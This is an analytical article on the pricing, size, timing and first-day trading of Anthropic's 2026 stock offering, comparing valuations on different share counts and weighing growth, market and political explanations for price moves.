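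Investors who talked about $1.5 trillion in October were probably also using the fully diluted count. Anthropic's shares were worth about $59 each in June, according to the calculation in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). At that price, the roughly 12 billion shares outstanding before the sale would have been worth about $700 billion. The fully diluted count of 16.94 billion gives $998 billion, much closer to the $965 billion valuation private investors agreed to in May.

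The fall in early November looks much smaller on the fully diluted count. Fox Business compared its figure of $1.02 trillion with the earlier $1.5 trillion, which suggests a drop of about a third. Fully diluted, the middle of the price range was $1.33 trillion, a drop of 11%. That midpoint was only slightly above the figures Bloomberg had reported.

The share price implied by the investor's suggestion of $1 trillion also depends on which share count is used. On outstanding shares, it is about $76, which was within the range Anthropic announced a few days later. On the fully diluted count, it is about $55, less than the shares had been worth in June. The investor probably meant the valuation that implies $55, because the Journal's report contrasted the suggestion with $1.5 trillion.

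### A higher price and a larger sale

Anthropic's filed terms stayed the same for a week. On 17 November the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. But Anthropic was already telling prospective buyers to expect at least $78, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Guidance Reaches $78 or More as Filed Range Holds* (2026).

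The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 980 million shares at $83 each. Raising the price or selling more shares makes it harder to find enough buyers, so companies often have to choose between the two. Anthropic did both, so the order book must have been strong. The Wall Street Journal also attributed the price to strong demand, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

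The increase in the number of shares also took the offering past SpaceX's record of $75 billion. It raised $81.3 billion, whereas the original 825 million shares would have raised only $64 billion, even at $78 each.

Anthropic had also given the underwriters an option on another 147 million shares. Banks usually sell such extra shares to their clients at the start. If the market price then drops below the offering price, they buy shares on the exchange to deliver to those clients, which helps support the price. If the price rises, they get the shares from the company instead. The underwriters had used the whole option by 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed.

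| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original sale to the public | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| **Total** | **1,440 million** | **$119.5 billion** |

Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of this, and Anthropic received the rest, before fees. Anthropic's share, added to the roughly $147 billion of cash, investments and unused credit it had at the end of September, gave it more than $260 billion to draw on. That is about 3.7 times the $70.7 billion of spending commitments due in the first twelve months, up from 2.1 times before the sale.

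The private sale is weaker evidence of demand than the public one. The seven buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC, all part of Anthropic's supply chain. Each had agreed to spend a fixed dollar amount at whatever price the public paid. For AMD, the purchase also met part of a promise in its July hardware supply agreement, Cape Fear Advisors reports. These companies were paying partly for a good relationship with a very large customer, so their $26 billion is weak evidence that $83 was a sensible price.

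But the other $93.5 billion was more than the investor cited by the Journal had thought wise, and almost as much as Anthropic had reportedly hoped to raise in total.

### Why the date did not move

EconoTimes reported that, as of 26 October, Anthropic was aiming to list in the week of 16 November. That timing looked doubtful for a few days in early November. Reuters reported that it was uncertain whether the road show could begin in the week of 9 November, and Anthropic's executives and advisers planned to review the terms. The road show began on 10 November, and the shares began trading on 19 November, within the planned week.

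Neither the investor who suggested postponing the listing nor the officials and campaigners who had asked for a pause succeeded in delaying it. The investor wanted to wait for calmer markets, which might have returned in weeks. Anthropic could address that worry with a lower price, and its first price range roughly did so. A lower price could not meet Levine's request, which was for Anthropic to deal with its own stated risks.

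The election result may have given Anthropic a reason to hurry. A delay of more than a few weeks would have pushed the sale into 2027, when Democrats were to control Congress. Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin, who had asked for incident reports in October but could not demand them, were in line to lead committees that can issue subpoenas. A company that expects hearings about its safety record would probably prefer to sell its shares first. This is a guess about Anthropic's motives, and the simpler explanation is that it had always planned to sell in November and found enough buyers.

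### What lowered the price

#### Slower growth

Slower growth explains about $400 billion of the $500 billion gap between $2 trillion and $1.5 trillion. In August, backers had justified the higher figure as roughly twenty times an expected $100 billion of annualized revenue. Sacra estimated annualized revenue at about $80 billion by the end of October, and twenty times that is $1.6 trillion.

Buyers in November paid about 19 times Anthropic's annualized revenue, compared with a little over 20 times in May. The multiple had hardly changed, but revenue was lower than optimists had expected.

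This calculation is rough. Investors normally pay a lower multiple when growth slows, so the match with May may be partly luck. Some may also have expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of December after all. But the dates fit too, since the $1.5 trillion figure was in the press on 1 October and spread after the investor day on 14 October, weeks before the elections and the worst of the market fall.

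Aman Verjee, an investor at Practical Venture Capital, also gave this reason, telling Forlini that enormous spending on computing, combined with slower revenue growth, had "given prospective buyers pause".

#### The market fall

The fall on 5 November probably explains the further drop to $1.33 trillion. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion was 11% below its target, and Anthropic's price range had also fallen 11% short of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had just shown investors its third-quarter accounts and received Levine's letter, but neither event involved OpenAI. Because the two shortfalls came at about the same time, the most likely cause is one that affected both companies, although two cases cannot prove it.

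Anthropic's price then returned to $1.5 trillion, which is harder to explain. The company published no new quarterly results between 10 and 18 November. The news for AI companies was mostly bad, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned the week before the listing. A rise in the wider market does not explain the recovery either. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that US share indexes ended 19 November at seven-month lows, which put them below their level on the day of the selloff.

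The first range was probably deliberately cautious. Darian Shirazi of the investment firm Gradient told Forlini on 10 November that Anthropic was probably aiming for good press coverage and a rising share price, since companies whose shares fall after an IPO usually face months of bad press. Lior Prosor of the venture capital firm Deep33 also called the low price a smart strategy. Events over the next eight days supported their view, although venture capitalists have an interest in describing a disappointing price as clever. The selloff also contributed to the low range, because a nervous market made caution more attractive.

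#### Politics and safety

Politics affected the price mainly through data centres. Verjee linked the selloff to opposition in Congress and mentioned Texas, Georgia and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres. If new restrictions delay those projects, Anthropic will have to keep renting expensive short-term capacity, which had already turned its second-quarter operating profit into a third-quarter loss.

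There is little sign that safety concerns lowered the price. The investors who explained their doubts in November cited computing costs, growth, data centres and competition. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the valuation "too rich for our tastes" and was unsure about the size of the market and "moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026).

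Levine's letter cannot have caused the fall to $1.5 trillion, because investors were discussing that figure before the letter became public. Constantin reports that a group of scientists signed a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic priced its shares above the range the same day.

However, the dates can only show whether new warnings changed the price. An investor who had always allowed for a disaster would have offered less from the start, and that offer would not have changed in October or November. Concerns about safety and politics are also hard to separate. The government had already interrupted sales of one Claude model because it feared misuse, and a Congress worried about runaway AI agents could intervene further. Some of the discount that investors attributed to politics may therefore have reflected concerns about safety.

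### What the first day of trading proves

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offering price. Grey-market traders, who bet on a share's price before it lists, had expected a rise of 27%. The shares slipped to about $107 by midday and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offering price. SpaceX's first day of trading in June was calmer, with its shares opening 11% above the offering price and closing 19% above it.

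The rise shows that Anthropic could have charged more than $83. The investors who said in early November that the market would not support a $1.5 trillion valuation were wrong. On a fully diluted basis, the first trade even valued the company at the $2 trillion its backers had wanted, but the valuation did not stay there long.

The rise was also ordinary. US IPOs since 1980 have gained a little under 20% on average on their first day, and companies that price above their range have usually done better. Such gains mostly reflect how banks price offerings. Anthropic paid its underwriters about 56 cents a share, or 0.7% of the price. At the same percentage, a price of $97 would have earned the banks about 9 cents more per share and cost their investor clients $14 more, so the banks had good reason to leave room for a rise.

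Anthropic sold 1.1 billion new shares to the public for $14 less than their first-day closing price of $97, a difference of about $15 billion. The cost to its existing owners was lower than that, because the company probably could not have sold all the shares at $97. In return it got a successful debut, which should help if it wants to sell more shares later.

The first day's price is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic is worth. Only about 8% of its outstanding shares had been sold to the public, and the price on a given day depends on the few investors who are trading. An enthusiastic minority can set a high price while those who think the shares are too expensive stay away. Sceptics can bet against the shares by borrowing and selling them, but that is difficult when so few are available. The price will be more informative once founders, staff and early backers are free to sell.

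Someone who bought at the first trade had lost 13% by the close, probably partly because the market was falling. The day before, the billionaire investor Ken Fisher had told Newsweek that investors should think twice about buying in the IPO or immediately afterwards, because better opportunities often come long after a listing.

At the close on 19 November, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was $1.76 trillion, almost exactly halfway between the two figures investors had argued about in October, so the result favored neither side. For someone who bought at that price to earn 10% a year for five years, Anthropic's annualized revenue would need to grow from about $80 billion to about $354 billion, or roughly 35% a year, assuming investors then pay 8 times revenue. The day's events gave the company more money to spend on that growth but did not otherwise change how likely it was.

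The share price is even weaker evidence about whether Levine was right to ask for a pause. He had warned that an incident after the listing could cause the shares to fall, and one good day without an incident is no evidence against that. If anything, a higher price means that pension funds tracking an index will pay more for the shares and have more to lose.
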